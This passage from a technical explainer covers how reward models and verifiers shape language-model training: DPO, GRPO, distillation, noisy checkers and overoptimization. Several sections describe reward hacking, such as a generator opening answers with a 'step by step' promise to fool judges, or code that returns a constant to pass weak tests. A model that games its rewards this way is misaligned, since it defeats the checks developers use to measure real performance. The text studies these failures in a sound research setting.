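The updated generator produces the next batch, so the overrated feature appears more often and training reinforces it more often. This reinforcement fades only when nearly every output has the feature and the baseline has risen accordingly. If a more extreme version of the feature scores even higher, the process continues.

### What the KL penalty makes the generator aim for

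DPO starts from a formula for the best generator under the KL penalty. To derive that formula, write the objective for one prompt as

Σ π(y) · [ r(y) − β log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) ].

Since r(y) is the same as β log exp(r(y)/β), the expression in brackets equals

−β log( π(y) / ( π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) ) ).

Dividing the products π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) by their sum Z gives the probability distribution π*(y). The whole objective then becomes

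β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term doesn't depend on the generator, and the KL divergence is smallest, at zero, when π = π*. The target of training is therefore

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β).

Suppose a prompt has only three possible outputs, and the reference model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2. With β = 1, the products are 0.5 × 1 = 0.50, 0.3 × 2.72 = 0.82 and 0.2 × 7.39 = 1.48, which add up to about 2.79. Dividing by that sum gives the probabilities in the fourth column. The last column repeats the calculation with half the penalty (β = 0.5).

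| Output | Reference probability | Score | Target with β = 1 | Target with β = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.50 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| C | 0.20 | 2 | 0.53 | 0.80 |

With β = 0.1, output C would get more than 99.99% of the probability.

Now suppose C is no better than A and should have scored 0. With correct scores, its share would have been 13% at β = 1 and 7% at β = 0.5, instead of 53% and 80%. In general, overrating an output by e multiplies its probability relative to the other outputs by exp(e/β), so an error of 2 multiplies it by about 7 at β = 1 and about 55 at β = 0.5.

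In this example, the average proxy reward rises from 0.70 for the reference model to 1.35 at β = 1 and 1.76 at β = 0.5. The average true reward falls from 0.30 to 0.29 and then to 0.16, because C has displaced B, the only output with a positive true reward.

Actual training stops short of this target, but the formula shows the direction in which training changes the generator. Developers also adjust the penalty by subject. DeepSeek-V3.2 reports that a weak penalty, or none, could work better in domains such as mathematics.

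### Making new preference pairs

In online DPO, the reward model scores several new outputs, and the best and worst become a preference pair. Swamy's team did one round of this with 25 summaries per post, but developers can do more rounds, sampling from the updated generator each time.

Only the ranking of the outputs affects the DPO loss. A pair whose scores differ by 0.01 counts the same as one whose scores differ by 5, so a scoring mistake matters only if it changes which outputs end up at the top and bottom. Overrated outputs collect at the top of a ranking and underrated ones at the bottom, so taking the highest- and lowest-scored of 25 samples gives clear contrasts but also tends to pick out the reward model's largest errors. DPO then raises the probability of the overrated output relative to the underrated one, as if a person had made the choice.

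Developers also use reward models to supply preferences for DPO that people might otherwise have given. This doesn't always require sampling again during training. *RightDiff* (2026), a paper on reward models that write out their reasoning, compares sources of reward by training the same generator, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on preferences from each. The sources include GPT-4o's judgements and reward models that output a number.

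### Training image models through the reward

Many image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it over a series of steps. Each step is arithmetic on continuous values and doesn't require drawing a token. If the reward model is also a neural network, software can calculate how a small change to each pixel would change the score, then work backward through the denoising steps to calculate the same for each of the generator's weights. This is backpropagation, the method used to train nearly all neural networks, applied to the generator and the reward model as if they were one network.

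A policy gradient only indicates which sampled images scored better, while backpropagation gives the changes to an image that would raise its score. Backpropagation can therefore train the generator much faster, but it also makes the reward model's mistakes easier to exploit. A policy gradient can't reinforce a flaw until a sample contains it, whereas backpropagation follows the slope of the score toward patterns that no sample has shown.

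Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, trained Stable Diffusion this way. One of their rewards was a model that predicts how attractive people will find an image. To save memory, they also tried backpropagating through only the last few denoising steps. When they trained for too long against the attractiveness score, the images came to look alike.

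The exponential formula predicts this for a very small β, where nearly all the probability goes to whatever scores highest. The attractiveness model scores one image at a time, so its score doesn't reward variety.

### Reward models that write out a judgement

A generative reward model is a language model that evaluates an output in words before giving a verdict. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes an early use in a large system, in which DeepSeek-V3 judged answers to open-ended questions during its own training. On RewardBench, a test of how well models judge answers, DeepSeek-V3 scored 87.0, or 89.6 with a majority vote over six judgements. Voting reduces random errors but can't correct a mistake the model makes every time.

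To make such judgements more specific, developers often give the judge a rubric, a list of criteria written for that prompt. In an experiment in *From Structure to Validity* (2026), a paper on writing rubrics, a frozen Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct decided separately whether an answer met each criterion, and a weighted average of the verdicts became the reward. If a criterion carries half the weight, a wrong "yes" on it adds 0.5 to a reward that runs from 0 to 1.

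The same seven-billion-parameter model also graded the trained generators on HealthBench, a medical test, by judging whether each answer met criteria that physicians wrote. A generator that had learned to get high scores from this grader during training could benefit from the same leniency on the test.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) instead uses a pass-or-fail reward for tasks such as preparing spreadsheets and reports. Beam is a 501-billion-parameter language model from the company Reflection. A judge with access to tools opened the files, checked calculations and scored each criterion. The developers combined the scores and gave a reward of 1 if the total reached a threshold and 0 otherwise. Most small grading errors don't change the reward, but an error near the threshold can raise it from 0 to 1.

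*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) drops separate numerical reward models. For tasks that a program can't easily check, the generator itself judges answers against rubrics, and reinforcement learning trains its judging along with its writing. The developers argue that the model can apply its own reasoning to evaluation, so it needs few human annotations. They describe the scores as highly robust. But if the model has learned something false, it can write it in an answer and then approve that answer as the judge.

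### Why one pipeline contains several generators

Even a single reinforcement-learning run uses several language models. DeepSeek-V3.2's training objective includes the generator being trained, the slightly older copy that generated the current batch of samples, and the frozen reference model. Reward models supply the scores, and a generative reward model is also a language model that produces text.

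Training in stages produces more models. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) names an experimental model, R1-Zero, and three intermediate checkpoints. The final model also learned from fine-tuning data made for DeepSeek-V3.

Since then, developers have added specialists. They train copies of one starting model, each on a single domain such as mathematics or web search, and then combine what the copies have learned in a final model. One reason is that domains need different rewards. *Beyond Teacher Assignment* (2026), a paper on combining specialists, lists the usual methods as comparing answers with known ones for mathematics, running the program for code, and checking the stated constraints for instruction following.

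Different domains also need different kinds of training run. Beam's developers trained an "agentic teacher" for coding, reasoning and office work, and an "alignment teacher" for qualities such as safety, accuracy and helpfulness. The reinforcement learning behind Beam produced more than 100 million attempts over four weeks. For the alignment teacher, the developers preferred shorter runs with regular human evaluation, because its goals conflict and its rewards are easier to game. Training the two teachers separately let the developers stop one to fix its rubrics while the other kept running.

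DeepSeek-V3.2's developers trained specialists in six areas, along with models for writing and general questions. DeepSeek-V4 has more than ten specialists, some of which differ in how long they reason before answering. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes twelve specialists for a 250-billion-parameter model built mainly for Korean users. The table shows the rewards each team reports.

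| Model | Domains | Source of reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *DeepSeek-V3.2* | Mathematics, programming, logic, agent tasks | Rules that check the outcome, plus a length penalty and a reward for keeping to one language |
| | General tasks | Generative reward model with a rubric for each prompt |
| *DeepSeek-V4* | Tasks that are easy to check | Rule-based verifiers or test cases |
| | Tasks that are hard to check | The generator as judge, with rubrics |
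| *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* | Mathematics, science, code; five kinds of agent and tool use; instruction following, human preference, safety, abstention | Verifiable rewards |
| *Beam Model Technical Report*, agentic teacher | Professional documents | Judge with a weighted rubric, reduced to 0 or 1 |
| *Beam Model Technical Report*, alignment teacher | Conversation, writing, fact-finding, tool use | Programmatic checks, judges with rubrics, and generative reward models calibrated to human judgements |

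The DeepSeek-V3.2 rewards in the table come from a final stage that trained all the domains together, and its specialists may have had different ones. Solar's description of its rewards is puzzling for the human-preference specialist, because no program can check whether people would like an answer. A model probably supplied that reward, however it is labelled. Of the rewards in the table, only those for Beam's alignment teacher are explicitly linked to human judgements, and a model still does the scoring.

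### Combining the specialists

DeepSeek-V3.2's developers combined their specialist models by having each one generate training examples for its own domain, then training a new copy of the base model on all the examples. The resulting model was only slightly worse than the specialists in their own domains, and a further round of reinforcement learning on all the domains eliminated the difference.

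When the final model, or student, trains on text written by the specialists, it sees only situations that they got into, so it gets no practice at recovering from its own mistakes. On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student write the text. At each token, the specialist for that domain, now called the teacher, gives its own probabilities for the next token, and training moves the student's probabilities toward them. For example, if the teacher gives a word a probability of 0.6 and the student gives it 0.3, training makes the student more likely to write that word. The loss is the KL divergence between student and teacher, averaged over the student's outputs.

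DeepSeek-V4's developers used this method in place of DeepSeek-V3.2's mixed reinforcement-learning stage. They and Solar's developers compared the two models' probabilities for every token in the vocabulary, which takes more computation but gives a steadier signal. *Motif 3* (2026) trained seven specialists and compared only the probability of each token the student wrote.

Developers disagree about whether to keep a reward during distillation. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) combines the teachers' signal with outcome rewards, and reports that the student matched or beat the best teacher in most domains. The Motif and Solar teams left such rewards out. Solar's developers reason that each specialist teacher's reward is "already implicit in its distribution", so adding it would be largely redundant. They accept that the student is then unlikely to surpass its teachers, but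 they need only one output per prompt. They also claim that the distillation stage has "no reward-hacking surface", meaning no score that the student could raise without doing the task.

### How a later model inherits a scoring mistake

If the reward is implicit in a specialist's probabilities, so are the reward's errors. Let r(y) now stand for the correct score and e(y) for the reward model's mistake. Training with a KL penalty moves the specialist toward

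π_ref(y) · exp( (r(y) + e(y)) / β ),

divided by the usual sum. A student that matches these probabilities has copied r and e together, and it has no way to separate them. Solar's developers are right that their student can't search for new weaknesses in a reward model that is no longer there, but it can still learn the ones that a specialist has already found. This is a deduction from the formula, and how much error passes on in practice would need measuring.

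Halving β also doubles the effect of a given scoring error on the specialist's log-probabilities, so that specialist influences the student more strongly. *Beyond Teacher Assignment* points out that signal strength varies between specialists whose reinforcement learning differed, and proposes bringing the domains toward a common scale. That would stop one domain from dominating, but it would not remove the errors in any of them.

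A final model can inherit a reward model's error through text in much the same way. In the three-output example, a specialist trained with β = 1 writes the overrated output C 53% of the time. Suppose developers sample two outputs per prompt from this specialist and keep the one that the same reward model scores higher. C then makes up 78% of the final model's training data. The data doesn't include the scores, so C looks like any other demonstration. Fixing the reward model at this point would not help the final model unless developers filtered the data again or generated new data.

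A filter works better when it makes different mistakes from the original reward. When Beam's developers collected examples of tool use for SFT, they kept at most three attempts per task, all of which had earned the full reward. Other graders then checked whether the facts in each attempt came from the tools' outputs, and whether the attempt had completed the task instead of taking a shortcut. For synthetic office tasks, the model that wrote the tasks and the model that first checked them came from the same family. The developers added a vote by a model from a different family, which rejected about 58% of the tasks that had passed the first check. Without human labels, we can't tell how many of the rejected tasks were defective.

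A student that performs as well as its teachers on the training tasks may also behave differently elsewhere. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, trained specialist teachers on maths problems and distilled each into a fresh copy of the same eight-billion-parameter model. On easier tests, the students reached 97% of their teachers' scores. On harder competition problems, they scored 8.6 percentage points below the model they had started from. The teachers had lost 11.4 points, so distillation passed on much but not all of the loss. These experiments used task rewards and benchmark scores and did not examine reward-model error.

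When Wang and colleagues used a 32-billion-parameter teacher that outperformed the student even on the hard problems, the student still ended up 3 points below its starting level on them, so a weak teacher doesn't fully explain the loss. The loss disappeared only when they combined a stronger teacher with broader training data. A specialist's faults may therefore carry over only in part, and distillation can add others, so developers can't use tests of the specialists to infer how the final model will behave on unfamiliar prompts.

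## When can ground-truth labels supply the reward themselves?

Ground-truth labels can supply the reward themselves when they are checkable answers, because a program can use them to mark every output the generator writes. Researchers call training the generator on these marks reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Cobbe's team also marked sampled solutions against known answers, but they used the marks to train a verifier rather than the generator.

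### From marks to weight changes

Many RLVR systems use GRPO (group relative policy optimization) or a variant of it. The generator writes a group of answers to one problem. A program extracts each final answer, compares it with the reference answer and gives a reward r of 1 or 0. GRPO then rates each answer against its own group:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r).

The result, called the advantage, is the answer's weight in the policy-gradient update. Suppose 2 answers in a group of 8 are correct, with a reward of 1 for each correct answer and 0 for each wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each correct answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. Training makes the two correct answers more probable and the six wrong ones less probable.

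If a share p of the group is correct, the advantages are +√((1 − p)/p) for correct answers and −√(p/(1 − p)) for wrong ones. In a group of 8, a single correct answer gets +2.65 and a single wrong answer gets −2.65, so rare successes and rare failures get the largest advantages in magnitude. When all 8 are correct or all 8 are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the group has no effect. A problem that the generator never solves therefore gives it no signal, even if the reference answer is reliable.

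Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues (2026), in *Mellum 2 Technical Report*, describe discarding such groups. To make up for the loss, they generate about 1.5 times as many answers as they need. They also leave out the division by the standard deviation and compare each answer with the average of the others in its group. In the example above, this gives +0.86 and −0.29. The ratio is still three to one, but very hard and very easy problems count for less than they would with the division. A problem that the generator solves once in 8 attempts gets about 44% of the total weight of one that it solves 4 times, whereas with the division it would get about 66%.

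Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so training also reinforces any false step in a solution that reaches the right number.

GRPO also limits how far one batch of answers can move the generator. It multiplies each advantage by the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one, and it stops pushing once that ratio leaves a range such as 0.8 to 1.2, a step called clipping. *Rewards as Labels* (Zhai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that the ratio shrinks the update for a token that has become less probable in a correct answer, though that token needs a larger update, and can make the update very large for a token that has become more probable in a wrong answer. In the paper's measurements, about 94% of tokens had ratios between 1 and 1.2, where the weights are nearly equal, so the problem affects few tokens.

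Their alternative treats the rewards as class labels. The generator learns to separate its correct answers from its wrong ones, using a loss that caps each answer's influence. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 52.6% on six maths tests, against 43.1% with GRPO. GSPO, another GRPO variant, reached 51.9%, so most of the improvement did not require treating rewards as labels.

### The same answers in supervised fine-tuning

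A developer with reference answers could also fine-tune the generator to reproduce them. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) compared this supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with using the answers to compute rewards, on the same problems and with two three-billion-parameter models. SFT trained the model to give the final answer straight after the question. In reinforcement learning, the model wrote out its reasoning first and received a reward of 1 if its final answer matched the reference. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved when the model always picks its most probable token.

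| Generator and problem set | Before training | SFT on the answers | Reward for a correct answer | Log-probability reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 3B, MATH | 17.1 | 14.4 | 42.7 | 43.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, MATH | 21.2 | 18.3 | 55.9 | 56.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, DeepScaleR | 10.1 | 9.9 | 28.6 | 32.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, DeepScaleR | 14.0 | 11.5 | 38.3 | 37.9 |

SFT on the answers made both models slightly worse, while using the same answers to compute the reward at least doubled their scores. The reference answers omit the intermediate steps, so SFT taught the models to skip them. Rewarding the final answer lets the models use any steps that lead to it. SFT on full written solutions would be a stronger alternative, but someone would have to write those solutions.

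Some of the gain may come from learning to present answers in a form the checker accepts. Tülu 3 reports that reading answers more leniently could raise a model's MATH score by up to 10 points without any training.

The reward in the last column needs no checker. The generator writes its reasoning z for a prompt x, and the reward is log π(a*|x, z), the log-probability that the generator then gives to the reference answer a*. Raising the answer's probability from 1% to 2% increases the reward by 0.69, and so does raising it from one in a billion to two in a billion. If the reward were the plain probability, the first improvement would add 0.01 and the second almost nothing.

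Models trained on the log-probability were also less confident in their mistakes. A reward for correct answers hardly distinguishes between giving the right answer a 1% chance and giving it none, but the log-probability does. The log-probability reward has a drawback when the model samples its tokens instead of always taking the most probable one. Llama then scored 34.7% on MATH, compared with 41.4% with the reward for correct answers.

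This reward can be computed for long answers too, so the team tried it on mathematical proofs and on Alpaca, a set of general instructions. Alpaca's reference answers came from an OpenAI language model, so its labels record a model's output rather than human judgement. In both cases the generator ended up fitting the references almost exactly as well as SFT did, but its reasoning nearly disappeared. On proofs, Llama's reasoning shrank from 474 tokens to 9. Kwiatkowski and colleagues cite work by Tang and colleagues in which a related reward eventually overtook SFT on long answers, after about ten times as much training. All of these long-answer comparisons measure the probability the generator assigns to the reference text, which is weak evidence of whether its own proofs are valid.

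### Why developers adopted verifiable rewards

*Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name RLVR and applied the method after SFT and DPO, to school maths problems, harder competition problems and instructions with checkable constraints. The eight-billion-parameter model improved from 84.3% to 87.6% on the school problems (GSM8K), from 42.0% to 43.7% on the competition problems (MATH) and from 81.1% to 82.4% on the instructions with constraints. The 70-billion-parameter model, which already solved 93.5% of the school problems, did not improve on them.

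They also tried adding a reward model's score to the verifiable reward. The verifiable reward worked better alone, and the reward model's scores seemed to add noise, especially to the average across all tests. But the algorithm also needed a second network to predict how much reward a half-written answer would earn, and starting that network from a reward model gave the best results.

DeepSeek-R1's developers applied verifiable rewards on a far larger scale. They trained R1-Zero from a pretrained model without SFT. Each training step used 32 problems with 16 answers each, and the model wrote more than five million answers in 10,400 steps. The reward was the sum of two rule-based scores, one for a correct answer and one for putting the reasoning between the required tags. R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew much longer, and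 it began to go back over its own reasoning, although the labels contained no examples of this.

*DeepSeek-R1* reports that its developers avoided neural reward models on reasoning problems because they had seen that such models were open to reward hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning. The generator found ways to score well without doing the task. Retraining the reward model to keep up would also have taken a lot of computing and complicated the pipeline. These reasons come from the team's experience, and the paper doesn't include a matching R1-Zero run with a reward model.

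R1's developers used reward models for general requests, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training against them could lead to reward hacking. The helpfulness reward model was trained on 66,000 comparisons made by DeepSeek-V3, not directly on human preferences. The developers had DeepSeek-V3 judge each pair of responses four times, varying their order, and kept the pairs with a clear winner. The final stage raised R1's score on ArenaHard, a test in which GPT-4 judges open-ended answers, from 75.6 to 92.3. DeepSeek-V3 made its comparisons using ArenaHard's prompt format, so the reward model may have learned which answers score well on that test as well as which ones users find helpful.

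Developers can now combine many kinds of check, as the software company JetBrains did for its coding model Mellum 2. Reinforcement learning used about 260,000 prompts for each of two versions of the model. Programs compared maths answers with references, ran tests on code, and checked structured output against a schema (a formal description of its required fields). For office tasks, a program replayed the model's actions on a simulated calendar or mailbox and compared the final state with the correct one. Multiple-choice questions are the easiest to check, but the team reduced their share because too many hurt instruction following.

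The services that computed the rewards included a language model that graded free-form outputs, although the developers describe every prompt as having an unambiguous programmatic check. Where the language model's grades served as rewards, training still depended on a model's assessment.

### A rule-based checker against a judge

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) provides the clearest numerical comparison. Cai, Wang and colleagues trained four generators on the same maths problems, once with rewards from a rule-based checker and once with rewards from a language-model judge. They scored the trained generators by average accuracy on six maths tests with known answers.

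| Generator | Before training | Rule-based checker | Language-model judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 27.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 49.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6 | 15.9 | 8.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 29.6 |

The rule-based checker did better than the judge every time, and Llama did worse after training with the judge than with no training. A stronger judge might narrow the gap. The experiment also covers only problems where a rule can be applied, which favour rules most.

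### The errors a checker makes

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) lists the absence of reward-model error among the advantages of RLVR, with weak test cases as an exception. This is true when no model supplies the reward, but the checker's verdict is still a proxy for whether the answer is correct, and it can be wrong.

A false negative is a correct answer that the checker rejects. Rule-based checkers often make this mistake because they can miss an equivalent formula, an unusual format or an answer inside a sentence. Cai and colleagues cite an analysis of one maths dataset in which more than 38% of the answers marked wrong were correct. This is a share of the rejected answers, so the chance that a correct answer is rejected also depends on how many answers the checker rejects. For example, if the checker rejected 60 answers in 100 and the 40 it passed were all correct,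 it would have rejected about 36% of the correct answers. If it rejected only 20 in 100 and the 80 it passed were all correct, the figure would be about 9%.

A false positive is a wrong answer that the checker accepts. False positives are more typical of language-model judges, which, like people, can accept a wrong answer because of how it is written. Cai and colleagues cite studies in which some judges accepted between 35% and 67% of wrong answers that opened with a promise to solve the problem step by step. A generator trained against such a judge can easily raise its reward by opening its answers that way.

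Tests for code can accept incorrect programs or reject correct ones. Weak tests accept programs that work only on the cases tested. Mellum 2's developers rewarded some coding tasks by the fraction of tests passed, which gives partial credit to partly working code but can also give it to code that doesn't attempt the task. For example, if half the tests expect the answer "false", a program that always returns "false" earns 0.5.

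Other tests are too strict. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 software-repair tasks. The Decoder reported the findings in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. The auditors examined 138 tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks, had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is 16% of the whole set, before counting any faults in the other 362 tasks, where the rate is probably lower because models failed them less often. The auditors also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training.

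SWE-bench Verified is a test for finished models, but developers build training rewards from the same kind of test. Human reviewers had also already checked it, which is more review than most training tasks get.

Finally, the reference answer can be wrong, in which case the checker rewards answers that repeat the mistake. If 2 answers in a group of 8 match the wrong reference, they get +1.73 each, and any correct answers get −0.58. If none match, the group has no effect. A wrong reference therefore does the most harm when the generator already tends to make the same mistake.

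### Correcting for a noisy checker

Cai and colleagues model these errors with two numbers. The false-positive rate ρ0 is the chance that a wrong answer passes, and the false-negative rate ρ1 is the chance that a correct answer fails. Let R be 1 for an answer that really is correct and 0 for one that isn't, and let r be the reward the checker returns. On average,

E[r | R] = ρ0 + (1 − ρ0 − ρ1) · R.

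Solving this for R gives a corrected reward:

r̂ = (r − ρ0) / (1 − ρ0 − ρ1).

With ρ0 = 0.1 and ρ1 = 0.2, a pass gets a corrected reward of 0.9 / 0.7 = 1.29 and a fail gets −0.1 / 0.7 = −0.14. A correct answer passes 80% of the time, so its average reward is 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1. A wrong answer passes 10% of the time, so its average is 0.1 × 1.29 − 0.9 × 0.14 = 0. These averages equal the true rewards, although individual rewards are still wrong.

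The correction becomes unstable as the sum of the two rates approaches 1. If both were 0.4, a pass would count as 3 and a fail as −2, and a few wrong verdicts could dominate an update. The correction also assumes that the rates are the same for every answer.

GRPO cancels the correction because it subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the standard deviation, which removes any fixed shift or scaling. If 2 of 8 samples pass, the advantages are +1.73 for a pass and −0.58 for a failure, whether a pass counts as 1 or as 1.29. Cai and colleagues therefore use the corrected values in the update without normalising them by group.

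A second version of the correction needs only the false-negative rate, ρ1. It gives a pass the weight ρ1 and a fail the weight ρ1 − 1, which are 0.2 and −0.8 in the example. The average weight is then zero for correct answers and −0.7 for wrong ones. Training therefore makes wrong answers less probable, which makes correct ones more probable because the probabilities must sum to one.

If the noise were the same for every answer, however, even uncorrected training should go in the right direction. According to the formula for the average reward, noise adds 0.1 to every answer's average reward and shrinks the gap between right and wrong answers from 1 to 0.7. The constant doesn't change the average gradient, and the smaller gap only makes the gradient smaller. Such errors slow training and make any KL penalty relatively stronger, but the generator doesn't learn anything false from them. Errors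 are dangerous when they follow a pattern, because the generator can learn that pattern.

One of the paper's experiments fits this description. The team trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with a simulated checker that accepted 20% of wrong answers. It rejected 5% of correct answers in a standard format and 45% of those in riskier formats, such as decimals. Its verdict on a given answer was always the same. Training without a correction lowered average accuracy from 20.3% to 17.6%, while training with each of the two corrections raised it to 31.2% and 31.9%. These gains are surprising because both corrections assume constant error rates. Part of the improvement may come from dropping the group normalisation, which also changes how much each problem counts.

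In practice nobody knows the error rates. To estimate the false-negative rate, the team had TinyV, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, recheck a random sample of rejected answers. Suppose the rule-based checker passes 300 answers and rejects 700, and TinyV accepts 14 of a sample of 70 rejected answers. That suggests 140 of the 700 were correct, which gives a false-negative rate of 140 / 440, or about 32%. This estimate assumes that TinyV's judgments are right and that every answer the checker passed was correct.

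Using this estimate to correct the update beat the plain rule-based reward by 1.4 to 2.4 percentage points for the four generators. Simply changing the grade from fail to pass wherever TinyV overturned it did worse than the plain rule-based reward for three of the four. Presumably TinyV passed some wrong answers along with the correct ones, and training then reinforced the wrong ones.

### When wrong rewards raise the score

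A rising test score does not show that a reward is sound, because scores can rise even when the reward carries little or no information about correctness. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on maths problems with different rewards and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Rewarding answers that matched a correct reference raised its accuracy by about 29 percentage points. Rewarding only answers that matched a wrong reference raised it by about 24 points, and random rewards raised it by about 21.

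The same rewards did little for most models outside the Qwen family, such as Llama and OLMo. Qwen2.5-Math often reasoned by writing Python code, which it couldn't run, and its answers were more likely to be right when they included code. It used code in about 65% of its answers before training and in more than 90% afterwards, even with spurious rewards. Training apparently brought out an ability the model already had.

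Random rewards should have no effect on average, but they improved Qwen2.5-Math, and Shao and colleagues traced the gains to clipping. With a range of 0.8 to 1.2, clipping sets a ceiling at 1.2 times a token's current probability. A token with a probability of 0.9 has a ceiling of 1.08, which it can never reach, while a token with a probability of 0.02 has a ceiling of 0.024. The ceiling therefore limits rare tokens more than common ones, and random rewards end up strengthening whatever the generator already does most. For Qwen2.5-Math, that behavior happened to work well. When the team removed clipping, the gains largely disappeared.

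Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, proposed instead that the model had already seen the test questions. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 question, and it reproduced the rest word for word in about 55% of cases. Llama 3.1 8B did so in about 4%. On problems published after Qwen2.5's release, Qwen's rate fell to zero. The team then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. Only correct rewards gave steady improvement on these problems, and random or inverted rewards did not help.

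The two explanations are compatible, since training can make a model more likely to use a good habit and to recall a memorised answer. Both depend on what the model learned in pretraining, and neither suggests that wrong labels teach mathematics. Not every bad reward helps a Qwen model, since the reward with format-dependent noise made a smaller Qwen model worse.

These findings weaken other evidence about rewards, including the checker-noise experiments, where two of the four generators were Qwen2.5-Math models and one of the six tests was MATH-500. Training with the rule-based checker raised the larger Qwen2.5-Math model's average score by 15.9 points but Llama's by only 3.3. To find out whether a reward works, a developer needs to do at least one control run with random rewards, train a model from another family, and test on problems written after the model's training data was collected.

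### Aims that no program can check

Reinforcement learning with a verifiable reward (RLVR) improves what the checker measures, but other qualities can stay the same or decline. R1-Zero reached 77.9% on AIME but followed only 46.6% of prompts with explicit formatting constraints, against 83.3% for the finished DeepSeek-R1. R1-Zero's reasoning was also hard to read and switched between English and Chinese. In Tülu 3, the RLVR stage reduced the eight-billion-parameter model's average safety score from 87.2 to 85.5, with a language model judging most of the refusals. Tülu 3 also reports overoptimization. With a weaker KL penalty, the model moved further from its starting point and its average score across all tests usually fell.

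Most aims have a part that a program can check and a part that it can't.

| Aim | What a program can check | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct mathematics | The final answer | Whether the reasoning is valid |
| Working software | The results of the tests | Untested behaviour, and whether people can maintain the code |
| Following instructions | Length, format, required words | Whether the response serves the purpose of the request |
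| Completing tasks with tools | The final state of a file or calendar | Side effects that the check doesn't record |
| Truthfulness | Short factual answers that are already known | Disputed claims, and true statements chosen to mislead |
| Good writing and advice | Length and language | Whether it is clear, original or useful to the reader |
| Refusing harmful requests | Very little | Whether an ambiguous request is harmful, and whether the refusal was justified |

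Developers can often find a rule that stands in for one of the missing qualities. To stop the model from mixing languages, DeepSeek-R1's developers added a reward equal to the share of words in the target language. This made the reasoning more readable but slightly lowered performance. Because the rule only counts words, a confused argument written entirely in the target language still earns the full reward.

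They concluded that nobody yet knew how to build a dependable reward for writing and similar tasks, and that scaling up reinforcement learning on such tasks remained an open problem. For these tasks, they relied on human-annotated supervised examples and limited reinforcement learning to a few hundred steps.

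## How does reward-model error get into the generator?

The outputs that a reward model scores highest tend to be ones it has overrated, even if its errors are random and average out to zero. Best-of-n keeps those outputs, and reinforcement learning makes them more probable. DeepSeek-R1 keeps training against reward models short because longer runs could teach the generator to exploit those models' mistakes.

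### How selection picks out errors

Suppose the true quality of a generator's outputs follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The reward model's score for each output is its true quality plus an independent error drawn from the same distribution. If developers sample 100 outputs and keep the one with the highest score, its score averages about 3.55, of which about 1.77 is true quality and the rest is error.

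Suppose a reward model's score is the sum of an output's quality and an independent error, each drawn from a standard normal distribution. The score then has a standard deviation of √2. The best of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.51, so the best of 100 scores averages 2.51 × √2 ≈ 3.55. Because quality and error vary equally, each contributes half of a high score on average.

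Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule. If quality X and error Z are independent and normal with mean zero, outputs that score c have an average quality of

E[X | X + Z = c] = c · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

If the error variance is four times the variance in quality, only a fifth of a high score reflects true quality. The highest-scoring of 100 outputs would then score about 5.61 but have a true quality of 1.12. With perfect scores, the selected output would have a true quality of 2.51.

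This is a mild case of Goodhart's law, the adage that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The score exaggerates the improvement, but selecting from more outputs still gives a better one on average. In the original example, the best of 10,000 outputs has an average quality of 2.72, up from 1.77 for the best of 100. Independent normal errors therefore can't cause overoptimization, in which the true reward falls. Overoptimization requires errors with a different distribution, or errors that depend on the output's quality.

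### Errors with heavy tails

Suppose instead that the chance of an error larger than x is 1/x³, for any x above 1. Among a million outputs, the largest error will be around 100, because 1,000,000 × 1/100³ = 1, and the next largest will be around 80. The best true quality among them is only about 5, so the output with the largest error nearly always gets the highest score. Since the errors are independent of quality, that output is on average no better than one picked at random. With 100 outputs, the largest error is around 5, and quality still affects which output wins. As n grows, the true quality of the best-of-n choice first rises and then falls back to zero.

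A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of a value above x shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of x. The normal distribution is light-tailed, so when errors follow it, the largest ones are close together and differences in quality can still determine which output scores highest.

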